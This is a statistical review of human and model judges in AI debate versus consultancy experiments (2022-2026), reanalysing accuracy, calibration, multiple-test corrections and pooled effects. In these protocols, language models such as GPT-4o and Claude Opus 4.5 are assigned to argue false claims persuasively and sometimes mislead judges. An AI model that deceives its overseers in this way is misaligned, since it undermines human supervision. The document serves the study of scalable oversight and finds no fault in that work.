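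There may still be a practical case for static debate, because interactive judges had to write their questions and wait 30 to 60 seconds for each new round. A developer might reasonably want evidence of a benefit before adding that time, but someone supervising a high-stakes decision might gladly accept it to avoid a quarter of the mistakes.

### Measures that leave more room

A judge who is 55% sure of the right answer counts the same towards accuracy as one who is 95% sure. If questions mostly turn hesitant correct judgments into confident ones, accuracy will not change. Khan and colleagues asked judges for a probability with every decision, so their data can be used to look for this benefit.

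The Brier score is one way to score these probabilities. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the chosen answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better, and a judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. Suppose judges are right 88% of the time under two protocols. Under the first, they are always 75% sure, so their Brier score is 0.88 × 0.25² + 0.12 × 0.75² = 0.12. Under the second, they are 90% sure when right and 60% sure when wrong, so their score is 0.88 × 0.1² + 0.12 × 0.6² = 0.05. The second protocol gives users much better information about which verdicts to trust, at the same accuracy.

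Brier scores have differed between protocols in other work with human judges. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that debate improved judges' average score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. Both groups started slightly worse than if they had said 50% every time, so they had plenty of room to improve. Measuring confidence beforehand also lets researchers compare each judge's scores before and after, which removes some of the variation between people.

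In the 2024 study, Brier scores were better in debate than in consultancy, and judges were underconfident in both versions of debate. Khan and colleagues saw no significant differences between the static and interactive versions, so they later merged them to study how judges varied in accuracy, confidence and Brier score. The results therefore show no sign of a large benefit in confidence that was not reflected in the accuracy figures, though a moderate one could have failed to reach significance.

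Stated confidence also has a ceiling, because the researchers capped it at 95%. A judge already at 95% could not report becoming more confident after a debater's answer. Confidence also depends on how researchers train judges. During training, the judges saw a score meant to reward honest probabilities, but many concluded that the best strategy was always to give the most extreme answer. The researchers removed the score and had everyone complete a calibration exercise instead. Judges may also feel surer simply because they took part in the conversation. The Brier score penalises false confidence only when a judge is wrong, which happened about 29 times per version.

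The logarithmic score that Michael and colleagues used leaves even more room for improvement. A judge who moves from 50% to certainty in the right answer gains one bit, but the average gain in their human debates was about 0.2 bits. The score penalises confident mistakes so heavily that a few can determine the average in a small study. Capping confidence at 95%, as the 2024 study did, would limit the loss from each mistake to 3.3 bits for a judge who started at 50%.

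Researchers can also discard uncertain judgments. In static debate, Khan and colleagues found that judgments with at least 75% confidence made up 65% of the total and were right 94% of the time. By itself, discarding the rest makes the ceiling problem worse, because 94% leaves less room for improvement than 88%. It also hides how judges did on the other 35%, where they were still right about 77% of the time.

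A more useful outcome is the share of all judgments that are both confident and correct. In static debate this was about 0.65 × 0.94 = 61%, which leaves more than 30 points of room for improvement. With 238 judgments per version, the minimum detectable effect is about 12 points. The study could have detected an improvement that closed about a third of the gap on this measure, but an improvement in accuracy would have had to close most or all of the gap to be detected. Judges could raise the share of confident, correct judgments just by expressing high confidence more often, so researchers would need to check that confident mistakes did not also increase. Static debate produced only about nine confident mistakes, too few to detect anything but a large change.

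Time and number of rounds have no comparable ceiling, and Michael and colleagues found their clearest difference between debate and consultancy in the number of rounds. Khan and colleagues fixed every debate at three rounds, so a good question could not shorten one. Even where judges can stop early, a debate may be short because a question settled the matter or because the judge stopped before hearing the rebuttal, as happened in several of the wrong judgments in 2023.

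### Weak evidence or too little room

Khan and colleagues offer a different explanation for why accuracy stayed at 88%. They argue that the debaters limited it, because honest debaters often missed a passage in the story that would have settled the question, or repeated quotations they had already used. Other results also suggest that quotations mattered most. Of the 16 judges who replied to a survey, 81% said they mostly relied on quotations. When GPT-4-Turbo was the judge, it was much more accurate with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

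Poor quotations contributed to 67% of the mistakes in debates, so better ones could have added up to eight points of accuracy, and an interactive judge can ask for better evidence. Poor quotations therefore explain why questions failed to help only if the honest debater still failed to find the right passage when asked. Honest debaters seldom ignored a question altogether. Khan and colleagues list this as a cause in 5% of wrong debate judgments, or about three cases. Since static judges asked no questions, those cases presumably all came from interactive debate, where they would make up a tenth of the mistakes. A debater can also answer a question with another useless quotation, and the list of causes doesn't separate those replies from good ones.

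Comparisons in which accuracy had more room to rise give mixed results. When language models judged 400 questions, the best was about 76% accurate in static debate. Every model judge was less accurate when the debate was interactive, which a ceiling effect can't explain. But GPT-4-Turbo wrote the judges' questions in the interactive debates, and people may ask better ones.

Consultancy provides some evidence that judges' questions help. Judges were about 5.5 points more accurate when they questioned the consultant themselves than when they read GPT-4-Turbo's questions, though the interval for this gain runs from −1.9 to 12.8, so it may be due to chance. If the gain is real, human questions may help when accuracy has room to improve. Alternatively, they may help only against a lone consultant, because in a debate the opponent already asks them.

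A later study of model judges gives some support to that last possibility. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that, on code and logic problems, removing the rebuttal rounds made no measurable difference to the judge and a single independent critique provided most of debate's benefit. This is only indirect evidence about questions from a human judge, because the removed rounds were exchanges between the speakers.

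Khan and colleagues could learn more from the transcripts they already have. They combined the two versions of debate when they listed the causes of mistakes. If questions drew out better evidence, poor quotations should have caused fewer mistakes in interactive debate, but with about 19 such mistakes expected in each version, only a very large drop would be statistically detectable. Reading what happened after each question would be more informative because it would use every interactive debate, including those that judges got right. If judges asked for the decisive passage and honest debaters rarely produced it, the debaters were limiting how much questions could help. If debaters usually did produce it, questions were working, but accuracy was already too high or there were too few judgments for the study to show it.

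A new experiment could use harder questions, so that accuracy in static debates fell to around 70%. If there was too little room for improvement to show the benefit of judges' questions, interactive debate should then produce higher accuracy than static debate. If the debaters were the limiting factor, the two formats should produce similar accuracy until the researchers gave the honest debater better evidence, for example by pointing it to the decisive passage and letting it respond when asked.

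Khan and colleagues leave open why pooling votes worked so well. Researchers could also test this by having six judges read the same static transcript instead of six different ones. If their combined accuracy still rose to 95% or more, the transcript already contained enough evidence and individual judges were overlooking it, so questions would have little left to uncover. If it stayed near 88%, the extra accuracy must have come from evidence in the other transcripts. That would mean honest debaters can find the right passage on some attempts, and a well-aimed question might help them find it in the first debate.

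## A 2026 study that corrected for multiple tests

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that people's accuracy in judging scientific claims rose from 41% to 58% after they read a debate. People who questioned a consultant did not improve. The published p-values already include a Holm correction, unlike those from the 2023 and 2024 studies, and the improvement after debate is still significant. But that test compares judges' answers after the debate with their own earlier answers. The data are much less clear on whether debate beat consultancy.

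### Five conditions and one session per person

The researchers chose ten scientific topics that most people know little about, such as exoplanets and quantum computers, and wrote ten pairs of statements on each, one true and one false. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false alternative was that the government funded research into supersonic flight and then abandoned it as not viable. Every false statement fitted a broader false belief, in this case that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

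Participants first chose between the true and false versions of the broad belief. They then chose between the two specific statements and rated their confidence. After reading a debate or questioning a consultant, they answered again. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, played all the speakers, arguing for three rounds with up to 100 words per turn. Judges had no source text or verified quotations, so they had to decide which speaker's facts to believe.

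The study had five conditions. In one, judges questioned a consultant. In a second, they read a debate and answered the same question again, and in a third they answered a different question on the same topic. In the last two, they answered after the debate and then discussed the question, either with other people or with two language models that took opposite sides. Each judge took part in one session, so none could affect more than one result. In earlier studies with about 20 judges, one person could affect several results.

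Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people through Prolific, an online research platform, and kept 507. They excluded people who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed others at random to balance the number of judges with true and false broad beliefs. The two numbers are close in the debate condition (47 and 45) but not in consultancy (48 and 32). The group sizes in the appendix add up to 493, 14 fewer than the stated total.

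According to a power analysis done in advance, the study needed 200 people, 20 for each combination of condition and broad belief, to detect a medium-sized interaction. An interaction here means that the effect of starting with a false belief differs between conditions. It is medium-sized if group averages typically differ by a quarter of a standard deviation from what they would be without an interaction. When about half the answers are right, that is 12.5 percentage points, a large effect on accuracy.

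The calculation also doesn't show whether the study had enough judges to detect a difference between debate and consultancy. With 92 judges in one condition and 80 in the other, the minimum detectable effect on final accuracy is about 21 percentage points. The study had only about a 26% chance of detecting a ten-point advantage like those reported in 2023 and 2024.

### The results after correction

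The counts below come from the percentages and group sizes in the appendix. The p-values are the published ones, after correction.

| What judges did | Number | Right before | Right after | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned a consultant | 80 | 41 (51.3%) | 39 (48.8%) | 1.0 |
| Read a debate, same question | 92 | 38 (41.3%) | 53 (57.6%) | 0.028 |
| Read a debate, related question | 89 | 45 (50.6%) | 52 (58.4%) | 1.0 |
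| Read a debate before group discussion | 127 | 66 (52.0%) | 80 (63.0%) | 0.118 |
| Then discussed it with other people | 127 | 80 (63.0%) | 79 (62.2%) | 1.0 |
| Read a debate before discussion with models | 105 | 53 (50.5%) | 57 (54.3%) | 1.0 |
| Then discussed it with two models | 105 | 57 (54.3%) | 60 (57.1%) | 1.0 |
| Majority vote of three judges | 72 groups | 31 (43.1%) | 45 (62.5%) | 0.028 |
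| Vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 33 (45.8%) | 47 (65.3%) | 0.028 |

The p-value for the related question comes from a test of whether final accuracy was above 50%, because the questions before and after the debate were different. The other p-values come from tests of the change from one answer to the next.

### How McNemar's test works

The debate result comes from McNemar's test, which compares two yes-or-no measurements of the same people. Of the 92 judges, 34 were right both times and 35 were wrong both times. The test excludes these 69 because they provide no evidence about the direction of change. Of the other 23, 19 switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong.

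If reading the debate made no difference to overall accuracy, a switch should be equally likely in either direction, like a coin toss. With *b* switches to the right answer and *c* to the wrong one, the test statistic is:

z = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*)

Here z is (19 − 4)/√23 = 3.13, which gives a p-value of 0.0018. An exact version of the test gives 0.0026, which is the probability that 23 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 19 to 4.

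*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) recommends against the exact version because it is too cautious. Across 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, the exact version produced a false positive 2% of the time on average, compared with the permitted 5%. The paper recommends either the simple formula or a "mid-p" version, which counts the observed split at half weight. The mid-p value for the debate result is 0.0015.

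All three versions give strong evidence before correction. The published p-value of 0.028 is 11 to 18 times as large as the uncorrected values, which suggests that the researchers corrected for a dozen or more tests. Neither the 2023 result nor the interactive result from 2024 could have met such a strict standard.

### Better than before, better than chance, better than consultancy

The debate condition could support several claims, and the evidence for them differs greatly. The table gives estimates calculated from the counts, without correction for multiple tests:

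| Claim | Estimate (95% interval) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Judges improved on their first answers | 16.3 points (6.6 to 26.0) | 0.002 |
| Judges ended above 50% | 57.6% (47.5 to 67.7) | 0.14 |
| Judges ended more accurate than after consultancy | 8.9 points (−6.0 to 23.8) | 0.25 |
| Judges improved more than in consultancy | 18.8 points (1.6 to 36.0) | 0.03 |

Only the first of these is the published significant result. The 92 judges clearly did better than before, but their final accuracy is consistent with guessing.

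More data are available for the first two claims, because people in the discussion conditions also read a debate and answered again before they talked to anyone. Including them gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%, a gain of 10.2 points (4.8 to 15.6). The p-value is 0.0003, which would remain significant after a correction for dozens of tests. Their accuracy after reading is also clearly above 50%, with an interval from 53% to 64%. Reading a debate therefore seems to have helped, though probably by less than the headline 16 points.

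Carro and colleagues state that "debate improves accuracy, whereas consultancy does not", but they base this on a separate before-and-after test for each condition. Bland and Altman (2011) show why this is a poor way to compare two treatments. They simulated trials with 30 people in each group and gave both groups the same true improvement. In 37% of 10,000 trials, one group's improvement was significant and the other's was not.

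If each of the two tests has power *P*, the chance that exactly one is significant is 2*P*(1 − *P*), which reaches 50% when *P* is 0.5. A Holm correction doesn't solve this problem, because it adjusts each before-and-after test without comparing the conditions.

The study's methods include comparing conditions with Fisher's exact test for final accuracy and the Mann–Whitney test, which compares ranks, for each person's change. But the only such comparison reported for human judges is between the two debate conditions, which differed by 0.8 points (p ≈ 1.0). Applying the Mann–Whitney test to the reconstructed counts for debate and consultancy gives p = 0.04, about the same as the last row of the table. Correcting for even two tests would raise either p-value above 0.05.

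The two comparisons with consultancy give such different estimates because the debate group started ten points lower, before anyone read an argument. That gap accounts for slightly more than half of the 18.8-point difference in improvement. The low start could be due to chance (p = 0.19). *On trial outcomes measured at baseline and after follow-up* notes that random assignment can leave small groups unequal at the start. But chance alone may not have decided who was in each group here. The 2026 study describes random assignment to questions rather than to protocols, and average pay ranged from £10.40 an hour in one condition to £19.63 in another.

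### Who changed their minds

Bland and Altman recommend comparing final scores directly, with an adjustment for where each person started. A simple way to do this is to separate the judges whose first answer was right from those whose first answer was wrong:

| First answer | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 34 of 38 (89%) | 23 of 41 (56%) |
| Wrong | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |

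Combining the rows, with more weight on the larger one, gives debate an advantage of 12.4 points (−1 to 26, p = 0.07). Using all 324 people who read a debate gives 11.1 points (−1 to 23, p = 0.06). This is close to the ten-point gains in the earlier studies and is fairly good evidence in the same direction, but it isn't significant even before correction.

The table also suggests that debate helped by keeping judges who were already right from changing their answer. Far fewer of them switched to the wrong answer after a debate than after a consultancy, while judges who started with the wrong answer corrected it slightly less often. This pattern comes from dividing the data after the results were known, so it needs testing elsewhere. It also appears in the larger group of 324, where 84% of initially correct judges stayed correct and 35% of initially wrong ones changed their answer.

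A simple explanation is that most judges believed the consultant. If half the consultants defended each answer, about 40 of the 80 judges would have met one who disagreed with them. 34 judges switched answers, so as many as 85% of those 40 may have adopted the consultant's answer. Judges this trusting would score close to 50% in consultancy, however much they learned from the honest consultants.

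Judges' confidence also rose more in consultancy (from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale) than in debate (from 58 to 68), and both increases are significant after correction. The extra confidence in consultancy came with no gain in accuracy, which supports the concern that a single persuasive adviser can make people more confident without making them better informed.

The two protocols differed in other ways. Consultants had the same word limit as each debater, unlike in the 2023 and 2024 studies, so a debate contained about twice as much argument as a consultancy, which probably favoured debate. Judges could question the consultant but could only read the debate, which may have favoured consultancy.

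### Regression to the mean

Because the debate group started low, some of its improvement may also have happened without the debate. Suppose 100 people guess the answer to a two-choice question they know nothing about, and by bad luck only 41 are right. If they forget their answers and guess again, about 50 will probably be right, although nobody has learned anything. This tendency for an unusually low or high score to be followed by a more ordinary one is called regression to the mean. *Problems in the reporting of acne clinical trials* criticises a comparison of two skin treatments for testing only the change within each group, which could not separate the effect of treatment from regression to the mean.

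The debate group seems to have started at a disadvantage by chance. Among its judges with a false broad belief, only nine of 45 (20%) answered the specific question correctly before reading any arguments, compared with 58 of 178 (33%) in the other four conditions. Because this difference existed before the debate, the debate could not have caused it.

The effect on the results depends on how many judges would have changed their answers anyway. Because 54 of the 92 judges started out wrong, if 23 judges chosen at random had changed their answers, on average about 13.5 would have switched to the right answer and 9.5 to the wrong one. That would raise accuracy by about four points, a quarter of the observed gain. Testing the actual split of 19 to 4 against this expectation, instead of an even split, gives a p-value of about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for a dozen tests.

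This doesn't make the original McNemar test invalid, because its error rate already accounts for groups starting with good or bad luck. But since this group started low, a repeat of the experiment would probably show a smaller gain.

Before any discussion, the 232 people in the discussion conditions improved from 51.3% to 59.1% after reading a debate, a gain of 7.8 points (1.3 to 14.2, p = 0.02). Regression to the mean can't explain this gain because they started slightly above 50%. However, the gain is only about half as large as in the main debate condition.

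### Voting with the same judgments

The two voting results are both significant after correction, but they reuse judgments the researchers had already collected, so they add less evidence for debate than they seem to. The researchers sorted people from the main debate condition and the two discussion conditions into groups of three who had read the same debate. They then calculated how each group would have voted before and after, although its members never voted together.

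Majority voting enlarges a gain in accuracy when individual accuracy is near 50%, even if voting adds no new information. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³, which changes 1.5 times as fast as *p* at *p* = 0.5. The 216 people in the voting groups made 43 switches to the right answer and 15 to the wrong one, an individual gain of 13.0 points. Multiplying by 1.5 gives 19.5 points, close to the 19.4-point gain in the majority vote.

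The grouping may also have been lucky, since the 108 debate readers left out of the voting groups gained only 4.6 points. Different groups of three from the same pool would have produced different results, so averaging over many random groupings would be more reliable than using one set of 72.

A panel of judges who are each right 59% of the time should still be right more often than any one of them, and Khan and colleagues found a large benefit from combining judges. But this study's voting results don't independently confirm that debate helps. Weighting the votes by confidence produced only two more correct groups than a simple majority did.

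### Plenty of headroom and wide margins

A ceiling effect is not a serious concern in this study, because judges were right about half the time before the debate and 49% of the time after consultancy. The ceiling is uncertain because the researchers took the true statements from specialist sources but did not have experts check them. Even if faulty questions limited accuracy to 90%, judges could still have improved on consultancy by about 41 points. The room for improvement was between 18 and 24 points in the 2023 study and probably 17 to 19 in the 2024 study.

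A baseline accuracy near 50% widens the margin of error. With 92 judges, the margin is about ten points either way, compared with under seven if they were right 88% of the time. The study could have detected a protocol that closed half the gap to perfect accuracy, but not a more realistic gain of ten points.

Judges were much less accurate after these debates than in the earlier studies, where they were right 84% to 88% of the time. Without verified quotations, the dishonest debater could deny well-known facts. In the paper's example, one debater describes Concorde's supersonic commercial flights, and the other insists that no aircraft could reliably fly at supersonic speeds. A judge who had never heard of Concorde would have to choose between two assertions.

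### Whether the benefit carries over to related questions

In the third condition, judges read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about another claim on the same topic. For example, they might read the debate about the 1970s ban and then decide whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 57.6% for judges who answered the question under debate. Carro and colleagues take this similarity to suggest that the benefit of debate transfers.

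But the interval for the difference runs from 15 points in favour of the related question to 13 points in favour of the original one. If nothing had transferred, judges would have scored about 50% on the related question, roughly eight points below the debate group, and a gap of that size is well inside the interval. The result is therefore compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

The direct test of transfer is also inconclusive. Accuracy was 52 out of 89, which has an uncorrected p-value of just over 0.1 against guessing. The paper's interval, which allows for clustering by topic, runs from 49% to 67%. Judges with a false broad belief improved from 31% to 48%, while those with a true one fell from 73% to 71%. The first and second questions were different, so a difference in difficulty could explain part of either change.

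Even a clear positive result would support only a narrow conclusion, because the researchers designed the questions to depend on the same broad belief and required each debater to argue consistently from the true or false version of it. A judge who learns from the first debate that supersonic airliners existed has learned most of what they need to answer the second question. A positive result would usefully show that people can apply a new fact, but not that debate makes them better judges of claims that nobody has debated.

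To show that accuracy is practically the same on both kinds of question, researchers would have to run an equivalence test. If they treated any difference below five points as unimportant and the true difference were zero, they would need about 1,670 judges in each condition for 80% power, compared with the 92 and 89 in this study.

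## Which effects survive when all the studies are held to one standard

The human-judge studies tested different numbers of comparisons, and only Carro and colleagues corrected their p-values for the number they tested. To see which effects hold up, we need to apply the same correction to every study, allow for clustering in the same way, and consider how much headroom each study had. The comparison should also include *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which has the second-largest set of judgments comparing debate with consultancy.

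### Debates about COVID-19 claims

The researchers in this 2025 study screened 650 people on Prolific and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. Judges gave an answer, questioned the debaters or the consultant over three rounds, and answered again. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, played both roles and could cite reference sources.

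Each protocol had 448 sessions. Judges were right 70.1% of the time after debate and 60.0% after consultancy, a difference of 10.0 points (95% interval 3.8 to 16.3). They also started 1.8 points higher in the debate sessions. Comparing judges who gave the same kind of first answer removes that advantage and leaves a gain of 9.5 points (3.6 to 15.3).

That comparison also bears on a pattern from 2026, when debate seemed to help mainly by keeping judges who were already right from changing their minds. The 2025 counts, reconstructed from the published percentages, show the same thing:

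| First answer | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 240 of 283 (85%) | 190 of 275 (69%) |
| Wrong | 74 of 165 (45%) | 79 of 173 (46%) |

Debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did. Its whole advantage came from judges who started with the right answer. In consultancy, about half of these judges abandoned that answer after talking to a dishonest consultant.

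The judges averaged 8.8 debates and 6.6 consultancies, which implies that only about 51 of the 68 judged any debates. Differences between judges may therefore not cancel out. If the intraclass correlation were 0.05 for judges and 0.1 for claims, the design effect would be about 1.6 and the interval would run from about 2 to 18 points.

### Fourteen comparisons in one table

The table labels each study by its year. The Holm correction treats all 14 rows as one set, because a reader who searches the whole literature for its strongest result has 14 chances of finding one that is due to chance. This is stricter than usual, since nobody expects a paper to correct for tests in other papers.

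The "tolerance" column gives the largest design effect at which the 95% interval would still exclude zero. A tolerance of 2 means clustering could double the variance before the interval reached zero. A dash means the interval already includes zero.

| Comparison | Judgments | Difference in points (95% interval) | Published p | Recomputed p | Holm p | Tolerance | Headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
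| 2022, one-turn: arguments added to quotations | 4,400 / 4,400 | −2.6 (−4.5 to −0.8) | None | 0.006 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 15–20 |
| 2022, two-turn: arguments added to quotations | 460 / 480 | −1.9 (−6.9 to 3.2) | None | 0.5 | 1.0 | – | 6–11.5 |
| 2023: human debate − human consultancy | 154 / 96 | 10.5 (0.0 to 20.9) | 0.04 | 0.043 | 0.34 | 1.0 | 18–24 |
| 2023: GPT-4 debate − GPT-4 consultancy | 87 / 76 | −2.1 (−14.6 to 10.4) | None | 0.74 | 1.0 | – | 12–18 |
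| 2023: gain with humans − gain with GPT-4 | 413 in all | 12.6 (−4 to 29) | None | 0.13 | 0.65 | – | – |
| 2024: static debate − static consultancy | 238 / 238 | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.0) | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.008 | 3.2 | 19–21 |
| 2024: interactive debate − interactive consultancy | 238 / 238 | 6.7 (0.2 to 13.2) | 0.048 | 0.043 | 0.34 | 1.1 | 14–16 |
| 2024: interactive − static debate | 238 / 238 | 0 (−5.9 to 5.9) | None | 1.0 | 1.0 | – | 7–9 |
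| 2024: debate − unaided judges | 476 / 480 | 27.8 (22.5 to 33.1) | None | Below 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 | 28 | 35–37 |
| 2025: debate − consultancy | 448 / 448 | 10.0 (3.8 to 16.3) | Below 0.01 | 0.0016 | 0.019 | 2.6 | Up to 40 |
| 2025: after debate − before | 448 pairs | 6.9 (2.2 to 11.6) | Below 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.042 | 2.2 | Up to 37 |
| 2025: gain for mainstream − gain for sceptical judges | 896 in all | 10.4 (−2.0 to 22.8) | None | 0.10 | 0.59 | – | – |
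| 2026: after debate − before | 92 pairs | 16.3 (6.6 to 26.0) | 0.028 (corrected) | 0.002 | 0.019 | 2.8 | 49–59 |
| 2026: debate − consultancy | 92 / 80 | 8.9 (−6.0 to 23.8) | None | 0.25 | 1.0 | – | 41–51 |

The 2022 and 2024 rows rest on estimated counts, and the headroom figures depend on the ceilings estimated earlier.

### Effects that survive

Five gains from debate remain significant. Two of them are gains over consultancy, one in the static protocols of the 2024 study and one in the 2025 study. Both would remain significant even with considerable clustering. In the 2025 study, the intraclass correlations would have to be more than twice the assumed values for the interval to reach zero. In the 2024 study, the same questions appeared under both protocols, so part of the clustering cancels out.

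The other three results compare debate with no help. The 28-point gain over unaided judges is the most secure of the 14 results, even though it compares judgments on different questions. The 2025 before-and-after gain narrowly meets the standard. The 2026 gain meets it by a wider margin because no judge contributed more than one session, but those judges started with unusually low scores, so the 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit.

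Debate produced a significant gain of 28 points when judges could not see the story being discussed, and a significant gain of seven points when the topic was COVID-19. The difference could be because those judges knew almost nothing about the story until the speakers quoted from it, whereas people already have opinions about COVID-19.

### Effects that depend on the set of tests

The 2023 gain with human speakers and the 2024 gain in the interactive protocols are each significant when tested alone, but neither is significant after correction for all 14 tests. Only the interactive result can remain significant after correction for two tests. Even slight clustering in the data would make either result non-significant, so correcting for fewer tests would not make either one secure.

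The harm from adding arguments to quotations in the one-turn study of 2022 is also borderline. Its corrected p-value is almost exactly 0.05, and accounting for clustering could make it non-significant. The upper limit on any benefit is more useful, because even with a doubled standard error, the data allow a gain of only about 1.1 points, less than a tenth of the headroom. This is the only null result among the 14 that is precise enough to count as evidence of no useful effect.

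### Nulls too imprecise to mean "no effect"

A simple way to judge a null result is to ask what share of the headroom the upper limit of its interval would fill:

| Comparison | Upper limit | Share of the headroom |
|---|---|---|
| Two-turn arguments, 2022 | 3.2 points | 28–53% |
| GPT-4 debate against consultancy, 2023 | 10.4 points | 58–85% |
| Interactive against static debate, 2024 | 5.9 points | 66–84% |
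| Debate against consultancy, 2026 | 23.8 points | 47–58% |

In each case the data are consistent with a gain large enough to matter in practice, and accounting for clustering would raise the upper limits further. The shares also show why counting significant and non-significant results is misleading. The 2026 comparison with consultancy counts as a null result, but its estimate of 8.9 points is close to the estimates that passed.

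Two claims about who benefits from debate are just as uncertain. The first is that debate benefits from more skilled speakers, which rests on the contrast between humans and GPT-4 in 2023. The second comes from *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, which describes the benefit as most pronounced for judges with mainstream beliefs. It reports gains over consultancy of 15.2 points for these judges and 4.7 for sceptical ones. For the sceptical judges' gain, the paper's text gives p = 0.2, while a figure caption gives p < 0.01. The counts give p = 0.29, which supports the text. But the two groups' gains do not differ significantly (p = 0.10), and the interval for sceptical judges extends to a gain of 13.6 points, so debate may well help both groups equally.

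### Pooling the comparisons with consultancy

Four studies compared debate with consultancy, and they give five estimates, because the 2023 study used two kinds of speaker. An inverse-variance average combines them by giving precise estimates more weight:

pooled gain = Σ(gain / SE²) / Σ(1 / SE²)

Its standard error is 1 / √Σ(1 / SE²).

| Estimate | Gain in points | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
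| 2023, human speakers | 10.5 | 5.3 | 10% |
| 2023, GPT-4 speakers | −2.1 | 6.4 | 7% |
| 2024, both versions | 9.5 | 2.4 | 49% |
| 2025 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 29% |
| 2026 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 5% |
| **Pooled** | **8.9** | **1.7** | **100%** |

Four of the five estimates lie between 8.9 and 10.5 points. The 2023 GPT-4 estimate falls outside that range, but it is so imprecise that all five are compatible with a single true gain (p = 0.5 in a test for differences among them). The next table shows how the pooled gain changes under other assumptions.

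| What goes into the average | Pooled gain (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| All five estimates | 8.9 (5.6 to 12.2) |
| All five, with the 2024 variance doubled | 8.7 (4.9 to 12.5) |
| All five, with every variance doubled | 8.9 (4.2 to 13.6) |
| All except 2024 | 8.3 (3.6 to 13.0) |
| Only 2023 with human speakers, 2024 and 2026 | 9.6 (5.4 to 13.7) |
| The same three, with the 2024 variance doubled | 9.6 (4.4 to 14.9) |

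The result does not depend on any single study. Clustering would have to multiply every variance by about seven before the interval for all five studies reached zero.

Results that fail the Holm correction individually can still be convincing together. The correction accounts for how often luck would produce at least one such result among many tests, while pooling accounts for how often luck would push several independent studies in the same direction. If debate had no advantage, two studies would both reach significance in the same direction only about once in 800 pairs. The two borderline results, the human-speaker gain of 2023 and the interactive gain of 2024, have a precision-weighted average of 7.8 points, with a standard error of 2.8 and p = 0.006. Each study was too small to settle the matter, but their errors are largely independent and partly cancel when averaged.

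### What could make the pooled gain too high

If researchers left unsuccessful experiments unpublished, the true gain is smaller than the published average. Bringing the lower limit down to zero would take about 12 missing studies, each as large as that of Khan and colleagues and each with an average gain of exactly zero. If every variance is doubled, five would be enough. Even five seems unlikely, because such studies are hard to run or hide. Khan and colleagues report more than a thousand hours of judging time across their human experiments. The group at New York University also published both of its negative results from 2022, although it later abandoned its pilots on code before they produced a proper comparison.

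Selection within a study is more plausible. Researchers can refine prompts, speakers and comparisons until debate does well, and a small study that just reaches significance tends to overestimate the effect. Either could inflate the average by a few points without creating the whole effect. The studies are also not fully independent. Bowman worked on the 2022, 2023 and 2024 studies, and Michael on the 2023 and 2025 studies, so shared design habits could bias several of them in the same direction. Only the 2026 study shares no author with the others.

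The tasks also differed. In 2023 and 2024 the speakers quoted from a hidden story. In 2025 they cited references on a subject that most judges had opinions about, and in 2026 they had no verified evidence. A ten-point gain is about half the headroom in 2023 and 2024, but only about a quarter in 2025 and a fifth in 2026, so the close agreement in points may be partly a coincidence. Odds account better for these differences in headroom, because a step from 80% to 90% counts for more than a step from 50% to 60%. Debate multiplied the odds of a correct judgment by about 1.6 (1.35 to 1.97), so the conclusion doesn't depend on measuring the gain in points.

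With only five estimates, we cannot rule out that true gains vary from task to task with a standard deviation of five points. If they do, the estimated average gain becomes 8.1 points (2.1 to 14.1), and the true gain on a new task could lie anywhere from about −3 to 20 points. There is therefore much stronger evidence that debate has beaten consultancy on average than that it would do so on any particular task.

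### Whether consultancy is a fair opponent

All of these gains depend on an adviser whom the researchers force to lie half the time. Splitting the consultancy sessions by the adviser's honesty shows how much this matters:

| Study | Debate | Honest consultant | Dishonest consultant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, human speakers | 84% | 88% | 60% |
| 2024 | 88% | 89–95% | 62–68% |
| 2025 | 70% | 84% | 37% |

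The ranges for 2024 come from the researchers' list of mistakes. In 14% of the wrong consultancy judgments, the judge trusted a dishonest consultant without plausible evidence. The ranges allow for any overlap between these cases and the failures to extract evidence.

An honest adviser was at least as useful as a debate in all three studies, and in 2025 much more useful. Adding an opponent lowered accuracy by between 1 and 14 points when the adviser was honest, and raised it by between 20 and 33 points when the adviser was not. The average gain thus depends on how often advisers lie. If judges are right with probability *a* when the consultant is honest and *b* when the consultant is dishonest, consultancy matches a debate accuracy of *d* once the share of honest consultants reaches:

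*h* = (*d* − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

In the 2025 study, consultancy would match debate if (0.701 − 0.374) / (0.839 − 0.374) = 70% of consultants were honest. For the human speakers of 2023, the figure is about 87%. These figures assume that judges are as suspicious as they were in the experiments. Judges who knew that most consultants were honest could do better by trusting them more. If they believed every consultant, they would match debate when 84% of consultants were honest in the 2023 study and 88% in the 2024 study.

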